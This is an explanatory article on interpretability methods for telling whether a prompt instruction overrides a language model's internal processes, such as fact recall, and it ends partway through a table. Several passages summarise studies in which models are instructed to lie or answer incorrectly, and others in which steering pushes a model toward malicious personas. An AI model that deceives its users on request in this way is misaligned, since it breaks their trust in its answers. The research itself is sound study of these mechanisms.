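# Which internal processes of language models instructions can override

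## What an instruction can change inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Users steer it with a prompt, the text they supply, which often contains instructions such as to answer in French, ignore an earlier passage, or give a wrong answer on purpose. Models trained to follow instructions usually comply, but the reply alone doesn't show how much the instruction changed the computation behind it. A model that gets a geography question wrong on request may have retrieved the right answer and then replaced it, or it may never have retrieved the right answer. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, try to distinguish such cases by reading and altering a model's internal states while it runs.

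Suppose a model answers "Rome" to the prompt "For this test, France's capital is Rome. What is the capital of France?" To ask what the prompt's first sentence changed, we need to know which parts of the model it could have acted on.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Most large language models are decoder-only transformers. Such a model works on a row of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that may run from several hundred entries to tens of thousands. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96), and each layer contains an attention sublayer followed by an MLP, or multilayer perceptron. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the vector at each token position as a communication channel, the residual stream. Every layer reads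 from it and adds its own result back in. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the step as

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $x_i^{\ell}$ is the stream at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $a$ and $m$ are the contributions of attention and MLP. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. "Rome" comes out because the sum at that position favours "Rome" over "Paris" and everything else.

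Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, where it stays until a later layer cancels it. A representation of "Paris" added by a middle layer may therefore still be detectable even when the model answers "Rome".

An attention sublayer consists of heads that run in parallel and move information between positions. Each head computes how strongly one position should draw on each of the others, then carries a weighted mixture of their information to that position. An MLP sublayer acts on one position at a time. Much of a model's parametric knowledge, meaning the facts that training has stored in the weights, seems to enter through the MLPs. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a simple example in which one direction in the stream represents the Golden Gate Bridge, and a single large weight in an MLP can activate another direction that represents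 "in San Francisco".

Recalling a fact takes both attention and MLPs. Geva and colleagues traced the process in GPT-2 and GPT-J, which are small and old by present standards, using about 1,200 prompts per model, such as "Beats Music is owned by". Early MLPs add attributes of the subject to the vector at its last token. Attention brings the relation ("is owned by") to the final position. Heads in the upper layers then use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector, which happened in roughly 70% of the predictions. On this account, when no false claim precedes the capital question, the stream at "France" gains attributes of France, including "Paris", the word "capital" influences the final position, and a head extracts "Paris".

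### What the causal mask rules out

Before an attention head in these models turns its scores into weights, the causal mask sets the score for every position after the current token to minus infinity, so those positions get a weight of exactly zero. At every layer, a token's vector therefore depends only on that token and the ones before it.

An instruction placed after a text therefore cannot change how the model encoded that text, only what later positions draw from it. This limit comes from the architecture, so training cannot remove it. In the Rome prompt, the first "France" comes before "Rome", so its vectors would be identical if the sentence ended in "Lyon". The second "France", in the question, comes after the claim, so its vectors can incorporate information from the claim. If the question comes first, the model loads attributes onto the question's "France" just as it would if no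 claim followed, and whatever changes the answer to "Rome" has to happen at later positions.

Decoder-only models do worse on multiple-choice reading tests when the passage comes after the question and answer options. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 such models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, the same material in two orders. The models averaged 69.3% correct with the passage first and 54.5% with it last, which is about what they scored with no passage at all. Unfamiliar formatting does not explain the gap, since it was nearly the same for models with and without instruction training, and five worked examples in the passage-last format raised accuracy by only about 3 points. The models also still had access to the options, because they could reproduce them at least as well with the passage last. Encoder-only models such as BERT, whose attention runs in both directions,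 showed practically no gap. When Ok and Lee put the passage first but blocked attention from the options to the passage, accuracy fell to 42.5%.

The mask alone need not cause a loss of that size, since the final position can still attend to both the passage and the options. Ok and Lee's explanation is that the model must do the whole comparison in a single step, using option vectors computed without the passage. Consistent with this, repeating the options after the passage recovered 8.2 points, and having the models reason in writing before answering roughly halved the gap between the orders. Reasoning helps because each new token comes after the entire prompt and can attend to all of it.

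Repeating the prompt works more broadly. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that giving Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models the whole prompt twice, with reasoning switched off, improved results on 47 of 70 tests and worsened none. *PARTREP* (2026) reports that repeating only the tokens that are hardest to predict keeps most of the gain in Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 4 models. Neither method bypasses the causal mask. The model encodes the repeated text with access to everything before it, but its encoding of the original text doesn't change.

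The order of the prompt limits what an experiment on instructions can find. In *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) distinguish sample tokens, the text the model must judge, from output tokens, the text it writes in reply. They pose the same yes-or-no judgements in three layouts: instruction first, sample first, and four labelled examples with no instruction. The causal mask prevents an instruction that comes after the sample from affecting how the model encodes the sample, so only the instruction-first layout can show whether an instruction changes that encoding.

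### Four routes to the answer "Rome"

In the Rome prompt, the claim comes before the question, so it can influence how the model processes the question and everything after it. At least four different computations could then produce the same word.

The simplest possibility is that the model never recalls "Paris". An attention head at the final position copies "Rome" from the claim, and either "Paris" is never added to the representation of "France" in the question, or no head moves it to the final position. *From RAGs to rich parameters* (2024) reports something close to this. When a passage contained the answer, the question's subject tokens had little influence on the prediction. *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) adds evidence of a shortcut from the answer word in the passage to the final position.

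Alternatively, recall may still run but return "Rome". In that case, attention carries the claim to the word "France" in the question and changes what the MLPs add there, so the vector encodes "Rome" instead of "Paris". The attention heads at the final position then process this altered vector as usual. The weights still hold the fact about Paris, because a prompt doesn't change them.

The model may also recall "Paris" but answer "Rome" because the prompt's claim outweighs the memory. Some attention heads add "Rome" to the final position, others add "Paris", and "Rome" gets the larger total. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) describes this competition in GPT-2 small, but *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) found that the heads that favor the fact seem to suppress copying in general, even when the copied answer is true. An answer of "Paris" therefore does not necessarily mean that the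 model's memory outweighed the claim.

Last, the model may recall Paris, keep it as the leading candidate through most of the layers, and replace it close to the output. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) partly supports this. After a Llama model is instructed to lie about the capital of Australia, a readout of its late layers shows "Canberra" while the model is still processing the end of the prompt. A similar pattern appears when the model answers truthfully, so this is better evidence that the model recalled the answer than that a late step replaced it.

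We cannot tell these routes apart from the model's behaviour, because all of them produce "Rome" and could do so with the same probability. Follow-up questions are of limited help. If a model is asked about the river in France's capital and answers "the Tiber", its recall may have been altered, but it may also have copied "Rome" from the prompt and then looked up Rome's river. Waldis and colleagues make a related criticism of test scores in general, because a wrong answer may mean either that the relevant information was missing when the model processed the input or that it was there but never reached the output. The difference matters in practice because a small change of wording might bring "Paris" back if it was present and narrowly lost, whereas a model that never recalled "Paris" has no such answer to restore.

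Internal measurements can do better, because the routes differ in what they leave at the final position.

| Route to "Rome" | "Paris" at the final position | Has recall changed? |
|---|---|---|
| No recall | Absent | Yes: it does not run to completion |
| Altered recall | Absent; "Rome" arrives the way "Paris" normally would | Yes: it returns a different result |
| Outweighed recall | Present beside a stronger "Rome" | No |
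| Late replacement | In the lead until near the last layers | No |

Real models are less tidy than the table. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) finds that recall is a sum of several contributions, and that some heads respond to the relation by raising the scores of many answers of the right type. The word "capital" would raise the score of "Rome" even with no claim in the prompt, and would raise the score of "Paris" independently of "France", so a faint trace of either city proves little. The routes can also mix, with some heads copying while others recall.

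The entries in the right-hand column depend on which sub-process one examines. A sub-process is a part of the model's computation identified by what it computes, such as recalling a fact or tracking the length of a line, regardless of which heads and layers carry it out. An instruction override is a change that an instruction in the prompt causes in an internal process, and not only in the output. Any description of an override therefore has to specify the process. When the claim outweighs "Paris", the prompt has changed the later process that selects among the candidates, but it has not overridden recall.

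Philosophers of mind have two older terms, informational encapsulation and cognitive impenetrability, for ways that processes resist this sort of influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), a system is informationally encapsulated to the extent that, while processing its inputs, it cannot use information from outside those inputs and its own store. A system is cognitively impenetrable to the extent that the beliefs and goals of the larger system do not affect it; the counterpart in a language model is a process unaffected by what the prompt asks for. The usual illustration is the Müller-Lyer figure, in which two equal lines still look unequal to a person who has just measured them.

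On these definitions, any encapsulated process is impenetrable, but an impenetrable process need not be encapsulated. For example, a model's recall of capitals might use the date of the surrounding passage, giving Almaty for Kazakhstan in a text set in 1995 and Astana in one set today, and still run unchanged when the model is told to answer wrongly. Philosophers dispute how the two properties relate. It is also harder to say what a process's own store would be in a model whose tasks all share one set of weights.

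### Instructions, statements and examples

Experimenters can push a model towards "Rome" in three ways. An explicit instruction tells the model what to do, such as "ignore what you know" or "answer incorrectly". A contradicting statement puts a false claim into the context without telling the model what to do with it. A set of examples ("Spain: Lisbon. Germany: Vienna. France:") gives the model a pattern to continue, in this case pairing each country with the capital of a neighbour. The Rome prompt combines the first two methods, because its claim is a contradicting statement but "For this test" encourages the reader to treat the claim as a stipulation, which is part of what an instruction would do.

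The choice between telling a model to answer incorrectly and giving it a claim to repeat affects which routes are possible. If the claim contains "Rome", the model can copy it, but an order to answer incorrectly supplies no answer. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave models factual statements and told them to judge each one incorrectly, as "True" or "False". A model cannot reliably reverse a verdict that it has not reached in some form, so consistent success at this task counts against the idea that the fact never came up. The remaining routes were still hard to separate. Long and colleagues interpret one analysis as pointing to a late change in the choice of token, while another found the largest shifts in the early and middle layers.

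If a model answers "Rome" after a false claim and an instruction to believe it, the claim alone may have caused the answer. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, avoid this problem by holding the claim fixed. Their prompts combine a sentence such as "The capital of France is London" with a question about France's capital and an instruction either to ignore the context or to listen only to it. They write the stored answer as $a(q, \varepsilon)$, the answer to question $q$ with an empty context, and the answer that the context supplies as $a(q, c)$. A separate variable, the intent $w$, specifies which answer the model should give, and only $w$ differs within a pair of prompts.

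Minder and colleagues give a model credit for a pair only if it answers "Paris" under one instruction and "London" under the other, so a model that always copies or always falls back on stored facts scores zero. The drawback is that they first fine-tuned the models on this task or gave them worked examples of it, and they searched for the mechanism in a fine-tuned model. What they found there did carry over to versions without that training.

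Language models seem to process examples and instructions differently even when both specify the same task. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compared prompts like "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago, Egypt:" with prompts like "Map a country to its capital city: Egypt:" on about 50 tasks. For each kind of prompt, they ranked attention heads by how much each one raised the probability of the right answer. To measure this, they took a prompt with scrambled examples, or with irrelevant text in place of the instruction, and replaced one head's output with its average output under the proper prompt. The top 20 heads for the two kinds of prompt had 7 in common in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models and only 4 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models.

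Summing the average outputs of the top heads gives a function vector. Adding this vector to the residual stream can make a model perform the task with no task description in the prompt. In the best models, vectors from instructions raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. They worked much better in instruction-trained models than in base models, whereas vectors from examples worked in both. Using the two together usually beat using one, although in some models doubling a single vector did about as well, so part of the benefit came from the larger size of the addition. The cut-off at 20 heads is arbitrary, and the two sets of heads overlap somewhat. Still, a study that induces wrong answers through examples may be examining largely different mechanisms from a study that requests them through instructions.

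## How probing, ablation and steering test for an override

To test whether an instruction changes recall or any other sub-process, experimenters change only the instruction before a text and compare the model's activations, its internal vectors, at the text's tokens. These tokens are identical in every condition, so any difference in their activations must come from what preceded them.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used such pairs to study Claude, Anthropic's family of models. In one pair, a passage about past events follows either a request to predict its next word or a question about when the events took place. The word "past" appears in their readout of the passage only when the passage follows the question. The model must have registered the tense in both cases, because its next-word prediction respected it.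 The question therefore changed whether the label "past" became available inside the model, not whether the model registered the tense.

The comparison also needs a baseline with no instruction, to show what the text produces by itself. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated concept. When they left out the instruction to think about the concept, it almost never appeared in the readout. But an instruction to think about citrus fruits contains the words "citrus fruits", and later positions can attend to those words regardless of what the instruction asks. A further control therefore mentions the concept without asking the model to do anything. This control matters because Gurnee and colleagues found that a bare mention can bring up a concept almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it.

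Another way to deal with mentions is to compare two opposite instructions that use nearly the same words. In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) told models to raise or lower a score computed from the model's own activations, and showed each model its score after every turn. A model that writes its own sentences can succeed by working out which sentences score well. Some models moved their scores by up to 24 points on a 100-point scale this way, but the scores moved just as far when other models of similar ability wrote the sentences for them.

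So Baldelli and colleagues inserted the same sentence as the model's reply at each of 30 turns, which left the model nothing to choose. Activations still drift, if only because the conversation gets longer, so they ran control sessions with random scores and subtracted the drift. Then they compared the scores under instructions to raise and to lower them. Seven of the ten models showed no control. For the other three (Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B), the scores under the two instructions differed by at most 2 points, less than a tenth of the largest effect in the design without a fixed sentence.

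### Probes: what an activation contains

To train a probe, researchers collect activations at one layer for many texts with known labels, such as grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then fit a linear classifier, which computes

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b)$$

where $h$ is the activation, $w$ and $b$ are what the probe learns, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability. If the probe is right more often than chance on texts it was not trained on, the property is readable at that layer. Waldis and colleagues did this for every layer with 5,000 sentences per task, averaging the vectors over the sample tokens or the output tokens, and repeated each probe 20 times with different data splits and random seeds.

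A flexible enough probe could learn to judge grammar itself from raw information about the words, and its accuracy would then be weak evidence about the model. Most probes are linear for this reason. Researchers also run control tasks, in which they train the same kind of probe on random labels. A probe that does well on random labels can memorise, so its success with the real labels is weaker evidence. A large gap between the two accuracies is better evidence that the property is in the activations.

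Even a well-controlled probe gives only a lower bound on how much information about a property the activations contain, because the model may encode the property in a form that a linear classifier cannot separate. If a probe trained on activations under a neutral instruction fails when the model is instructed to answer wrongly, the information may be gone, or it may have moved to another direction in the residual stream. Training a second probe under the new instruction helps distinguish these cases. If the second probe succeeds, the instruction changed how the model encodes the information without removing it.

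The bigger problem is that a model might not use the information a probe finds. The property may be a by-product of something else the model computes, or it may lie along a direction that no later layer uses. Waldis and colleagues found that probe accuracy at the sample tokens had little relation to how well the models answered.

Later layers may also erase what a probe finds. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream, over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, each layer through roughly the first two-thirds of the network tended to partly oppose what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between the two additions was about −0.2, on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same direction). These layers cancelled some of the strongest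 directions almost entirely and reinforced others.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer proposes several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but they did not test this explanation directly. Even if it is wrong, the opposition between adjacent layers makes a single-layer probe risky, because the probe may detect a feature that the next layer removes. In an override experiment, if a concept appears at layer 12 under one instruction but not another, that difference is more convincing if it persists at layers 13 and 14.

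### Ablation: what the behaviour depends on

Ablation goes beyond probing by removing something and observing what changes. Researchers can remove the output of an attention head or a whole layer, replacing it with zeros, with its average, or with its output on another prompt. They can also remove a single direction from the residual stream by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it:

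$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is the direction, scaled to length 1. Researchers cut an attention path by setting the attention scores between chosen positions to minus infinity, as the causal mask does for later tokens. For example, Waldis and colleagues cut the path from the instruction to the sample tokens but left its path to the output open.

Removing almost any large enough part of a model changes its behaviour, so researchers need to remove random components of the same size for comparison. If removing ten chosen heads lowers accuracy by as much as removing ten random ones, the chosen heads have no special role. The random components should also be about as active as the chosen ones, because removing components that contribute nothing doesn't provide a useful comparison.

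The opposite error is harder to catch. Removing a component the model relies on may change little, because later layers compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. They measured each layer's importance in two ways, both based on the leading answer's logit, which is its score before conversion to a probability. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit while everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when they replace the layer's output and let later layers respond.

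For most layers and prompts, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect, even though removal also deprives later layers of its output. After McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Late MLP layers also compensated. They normally lower the score of the leading answer, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

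In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a layer contributes 10 units to the right answer's logit, removing it might therefore lower that logit by only 3. The model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and that had been an earlier explanation for such backup behaviour. McGrath and colleagues conclude that a component can be important even when ablating it has a weak effect, and that researchers also need to look at how later layers respond.

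Patrawala and colleagues found a related response when they scaled one layer's output between zero and twice its normal size. The next layer's opposition increased almost linearly with the size of that output. When they removed the output, the next layer often began adding something similar to what was missing, most clearly in the early layers. They caution that a model never encounters such states in normal use, and that this compensation may have a different cause from the ordinary opposition between layers. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the ordinary opposition.

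Self-repair can hide an override, just as it can hide a component's importance. An instruction might weaken the heads that normally retrieve a fact, and later layers might then compensate for part of the loss. A probe near the output would detect the fact about as well as usual, even though the instruction had changed how the model retrieved it.

### Steering: what the behaviour follows

To steer a model, researchers add a vector to its activations while it runs:

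$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The vector $v$ sets the direction of the push and the number $\alpha$ sets its strength and sign. They usually obtain $v$ by comparing activations on contrasting prompts. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the two commonest recipes. Activation Addition subtracts the activation on one prompt from the activation on another. Contrastive Activation Addition averages this difference over many pairs:

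$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h(x_i^{+}) - h(x_i^{-})\right)$$

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question with two answers appended, one that fits the target behaviour ($x_i^{+}$) and one that doesn't ($x_i^{-}$). Averaging over pairs removes most of what is specific to individual questions, but keeps the behaviour and anything else that differs consistently between the two sets.

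For an override test, the contrasting prompts can be the same text under two instructions. Researchers can then add $v$ when the instruction is absent to see whether this has the same effect as the instruction. They can also subtract $v$ when the instruction is present to see whether the model behaves as if the instruction were gone. If both work, the instruction's effect probably depends on the change that $v$ captures.

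Steering experiments also need controls. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) computes the vector from half of its 100 items, tests it on the other half, and includes a run with $\alpha = 0$ to catch any differences caused by the test set-up. Vector length also needs to be controlled, because a longer vector tends to change behaviour more, whatever its direction. When *Steering Awareness* (2025) compares vectors from different extraction methods, it rescales them to the same length so that any remaining difference comes from direction. Comparing a steering vector with a random vector of the same length also isolates the effect of direction.

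Choosing the strength is harder. Weak steering may have no effect, while strong steering puts the model into a state that no ordinary text would produce, where its behaviour may reveal little about how it normally works. Patrawala and colleagues note that earlier work had to amplify features to as much as ten times their highest natural value. They suggest that steering has to overcome the next layer's correction, which begins to weaken once a layer's output has more than doubled. If they are right, steering works best at strengths where the model is no longer running normally.

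A steering vector that works on average may still fail on many prompts. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues in which the same vector worked on some inputs, did little on others, and had the opposite effect on still others. An average near zero can therefore hide large effects that cancel out. Results for a range of strengths and for individual prompts are more informative than a single average.

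### The Jacobian lens and the coordinate swap

Probes require labelled examples, and each one detects only the property its makers chose. Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which avoids both limits by starting from the model's own vocabulary. It identifies the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later.

Suppose we nudge the residual stream slightly at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer vector at that position and every later one. For a very small nudge, the shift at position $t'$ is a linear function of it, and the matrix that describes this function is the Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's pretraining text:

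$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The averaging is essential because an activation's effect can depend on the prompt. If a prompt asks about legs, an activation about spiders might make the word "eight" more likely. Averaging over many unrelated prompts removes most of these prompt-specific effects and leaves the general tendency to mention spiders.

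To read an activation, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and apply the model's usual output step, in which the matrix $W_U$ assigns a score to every token in the vocabulary:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

The result is a ranking of tokens, and the top entries describe the activation. An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and treats every layer as if it used the final layer's format. This works well near the output but poorly in earlier layers. *J-Space* (2026), an article that explains the method, compares the two tools on a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" tops the J-lens ranking at layers 22 to 24 of 34, while the logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26.

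Each token has its own J-lens vector, a row of the matrix $W_U J_\ell$. There are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so almost any activation could be built from these vectors in many different ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations made by adding positive amounts of only a few J-lens vectors, usually 25 or fewer. The point in the J-space closest to an activation is its J-space component, and the remainder is its non-J-space component. Researchers can then test separately whether an instruction changes each component. The J-space component never accounts for more than about 10% of the variance in the activations.

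They can also use the vectors to replace one concept with another. Let $v_s$ and $v_t$ be the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", and let $V = [v_s\;v_t]$. The swap first reads how much of each the activation contains, $c = V^{\dagger}h$, then exchanges the two amounts:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Here $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$, and $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which gives the correct amount of each vector even though the two are not at right angles. If the activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the patched version contains 1 and 5. The part of the activation at right angles to both vectors stays the same. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, this swap changes its answer from 8 to 6.

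Unlike ordinary steering, the swap takes its strength from the activation itself, so the experimenter doesn't have to guess a value for $\alpha$. It still fails often. In *J-Space*, swapping one country for another produced the correct answer for the new country in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling the strength raised this to 101. A failed swap is therefore only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

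Another problem is that after a swap outside the J-space, later layers may recompute the concept from the change and write it into the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues tested for this by clamping the relevant J-lens coordinates, which means holding them at their values from an undisturbed run. If clamping removes the effect of the swap, that effect must have passed through the J-space.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. It has vectors only for concepts that correspond to a single token, though extensions can handle some longer phrases. Its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they just show the next token. The number of vectors the J-space allows is somewhat arbitrary.

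The lens also selects representations for their tendency to produce words, so we should expect them to influence what the model says. The lens can miss anything that the model represents in a form it is not ready to put into words. In the tense example, an experimenter who relied on the J-lens alone would have concluded that the model did not register the tense when its task was to predict the next word.

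### Combining the results

Probes and the J-lens show whether an instruction changes a representation. Ablation, steering and swaps show whether the model's behaviour depends on that representation. Neither result is enough to establish an override.

| | Changing the representation changes behaviour | Changing it does not change behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **The instruction changes the representation** | Override, if undoing the change also undoes the instruction's effect | Probably a side effect, unless self-repair or a weak intervention hid the dependence |
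| **The instruction leaves it unchanged** | The process resists this instruction, which must act somewhere else | No verdict: the representation may have no role in the task |

The condition in the top left cell is needed because an instruction might change a representation slightly, without that change affecting the output, and alter the output in some other way. To rule this out, researchers can keep the instruction in the prompt but restore the representation to the value it has without the instruction. If the model then answers as though it had received no instruction, the instruction altered the output by changing that representation.

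In an invented example, researchers ask a model 400 questions about capitals and put one of four texts before each. They test whether a probe at the end of the question can pick the right capital from 20 candidates. They then swap the right capital for that of a neighbouring country and, as a control, make a random change of the same size.

| Text before the question | Probe finds the right capital | Model gives the right capital | After the swap | After the random change |
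|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 95% | 30% | 94% |
| "Answer correctly." | 93% | 96% | 29% | 95% |
| "Some people answer incorrectly." | 91% | 94% | 31% | 93% |
| "Answer incorrectly." | 90% | 4% | 33% | 5% |

The instruction to answer incorrectly greatly changes the model's answers but hardly affects the probe's accuracy. With 400 questions, a gap of 2 points from the baseline could easily be chance. The swap changes the model's accuracy in every row, which shows that the representation affects its answers. In the last row accuracy rises, because the model now treats the neighbour's capital as the right answer and avoids it, which sometimes leads it to name the true one. The case belongs in the bottom left cell because the model still recalls the capital despite the instruction, and a later process uses it to choose a wrong answer.

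If the probe's accuracy had fallen to 30% in the last row only, the case might belong in the top left, and the researchers would next restore the representation of the capital. If it had fallen to 30% in the last two rows, the cause would probably be the word "incorrectly", which appears in both, rather than the request to answer wrongly.

Each verdict applies to one process, one instruction and one model. It also depends on where the researchers looked, since a representation may stay the same at the end of the question but change at the first token of the answer.

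### Setting an instruction against a steering vector

The experiments so far use steering to find out how an instruction works. Researchers can also make the prompt and the vector push in opposite directions. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), the prompt contains a user's wrong suggestion, and the steering vector has to counteract it. The vector is the average difference between activations with and without the suggestion, at the last token of the prompt. The measure of success is the margin between the two answers,

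$$\Delta s = s(\text{correct}) - s(\text{suggested wrong})$$

where $s$ is the model's score for an answer. The layer, the strength and even the sign of the push come from trying out many combinations on a separate set of questions, so there is no assumption that subtracting the vector is what helps. A suggestion of this kind is closer to a contradicting statement than to an instruction, but the same procedure would work for either.

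When the prompt and the vector compete, the result depends on how far the prompt has already moved the model. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of a persona answering yes-or-no questions, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, and steered it with varying strength at the same time. They describe the model's tendency to adopt the persona $c$ rather than its usual behaviour $c'$, after a context $x$, with Bayes' rule:

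$$\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

On this account, steering changes the first term on the right and the examples change the second, so their effects are additive. The resulting formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's answers at steering strengths that were not used to fit it.

The terms are log-odds, so the same amount of steering can have very different effects on behaviour. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises the probability of the persona's answer from 50% to 88% if the model was undecided, but only from about 2% to 12% if the prompt had put the log-odds at −4. An experimenter who looked only at the chosen answers might conclude that the prompt had blocked the steering, when the two effects had added up. Log-odds are therefore the better measure. However, Bigelow and colleagues used examples rather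 than instructions, and the two seem to work through partly different attention heads, so the effects may not add up in the same way for instructions.

Models occasionally recover from steering mid-reply. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) tested five models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families on 38 requests to explain how to do something, such as calculate a probability. As each model replied, they steered it towards an unrelated topic at every token. They took the topics from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They set the steering strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance. Another language model scored the replies and marked where a reply explicitly started over, with a phrase like "wait, that's not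 right".

Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model, started over in 7.4% of its replies, and in 3.8% of all replies its last attempt was better than its first. The four smaller models improved in this way in fewer than 1% of replies. Without steering, none of the models started over in 7,892 replies. In one example, the model was steered towards body positions and explained probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying, which scored 0. It then said it had made a mistake and gave an explanation that scored 75, but that also mentioned a law of optics for no apparent reason. The steering was still on, and its effect had weakened but not disappeared.

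Instructions made these recoveries more common. McKenzie and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to stop and return to the question whenever it noticed it was drifting. The 70-billion-parameter model then started over in 31.7% of its replies and improved its answer in 14.8%. About half of the restarts led to a better answer with or without the instruction, so the gain came from more frequent restarts.

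Reading its own off-topic text is evidently enough to make the model start over, without any monitoring of its own activations. McKenzie and colleagues took the off-topic openings of steered replies and had the same model continue them without steering. It started over in 7.0 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% for steered replies to the same requests, and about 95% of these restarts succeeded. The instruction therefore need not have strengthened any such monitoring. It may simply have made phrases like "wait" more likely, a possibility that McKenzie and colleagues leave open.

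The improvement after a restart is harder to explain. In 447 of these recoveries, the researchers compared the text after the restart with what the steered model wrote when given an on-topic opening of the same length. On a different 100-point relevance scale, the steered model scored 8.7 with no opening, 30.4 with the supplied opening and 54.5 after its own restart. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The rest may come from the particular wording of the correction or from an internal process that counteracts the steering.

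An ablation gives some evidence that internal processes contribute to recovery. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 features whose activity differed between on-topic and off-topic replies, and switching them off reduced successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. When they instead switched off 26 random features with about the same activity, the rate was 4.2%, which is within the margin of error of the original 3.8%. But roughly half of the 26 features they had identified were more active during on-topic text, so these features are not simply detectors of digression.

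The experiment fills in only part of one row of the two-by-two table. The instruction changed how often the model recovered, but the recovery rates do not show whether the instruction weakened the injected topic in the layers after the steering. Testing that would require measuring the topic's strength in those layers with and without the instruction, at tokens where the text is still the same in both cases.

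## Whether instructions change how the input text is read

A person checking a page for grammatical mistakes reads it differently from one who only wants the gist. Cognitive psychologists attribute this to a task set, a state that an instruction creates and that directs attention during both reading and answering. Waldis and colleagues tested whether instructions also act at both stages in a language model, which they call "processing" (encoding the text) and "production" (writing the reply).

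A decoder-only model has no separate parts for processing the input and producing the output, so Waldis and colleagues use token positions as a stand-in. They treat the vectors at the sample tokens as processing and those at the output tokens as production. They acknowledge that this boundary is rough, because in the upper layers the vectors at the sample tokens already contain information used to prepare the answer. The division still lets them look for an override at each stage.

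### Five judgements in three layouts

The judgements come from five existing data sets, which Waldis and colleagues converted to a yes-or-no format.

| Data set | What the model judges | Two versions of an item |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Is the text grammatical? | "The patients care for Adam" / "The patient care for Adam" |
| StereoSet | Does it contain a stereotype? | A strong mover carries a couch / a weak mover does |
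| oLMpics | Does the reasoning hold together? | "It was not manly, it was really unmanly" / the same with "really" for "not" |
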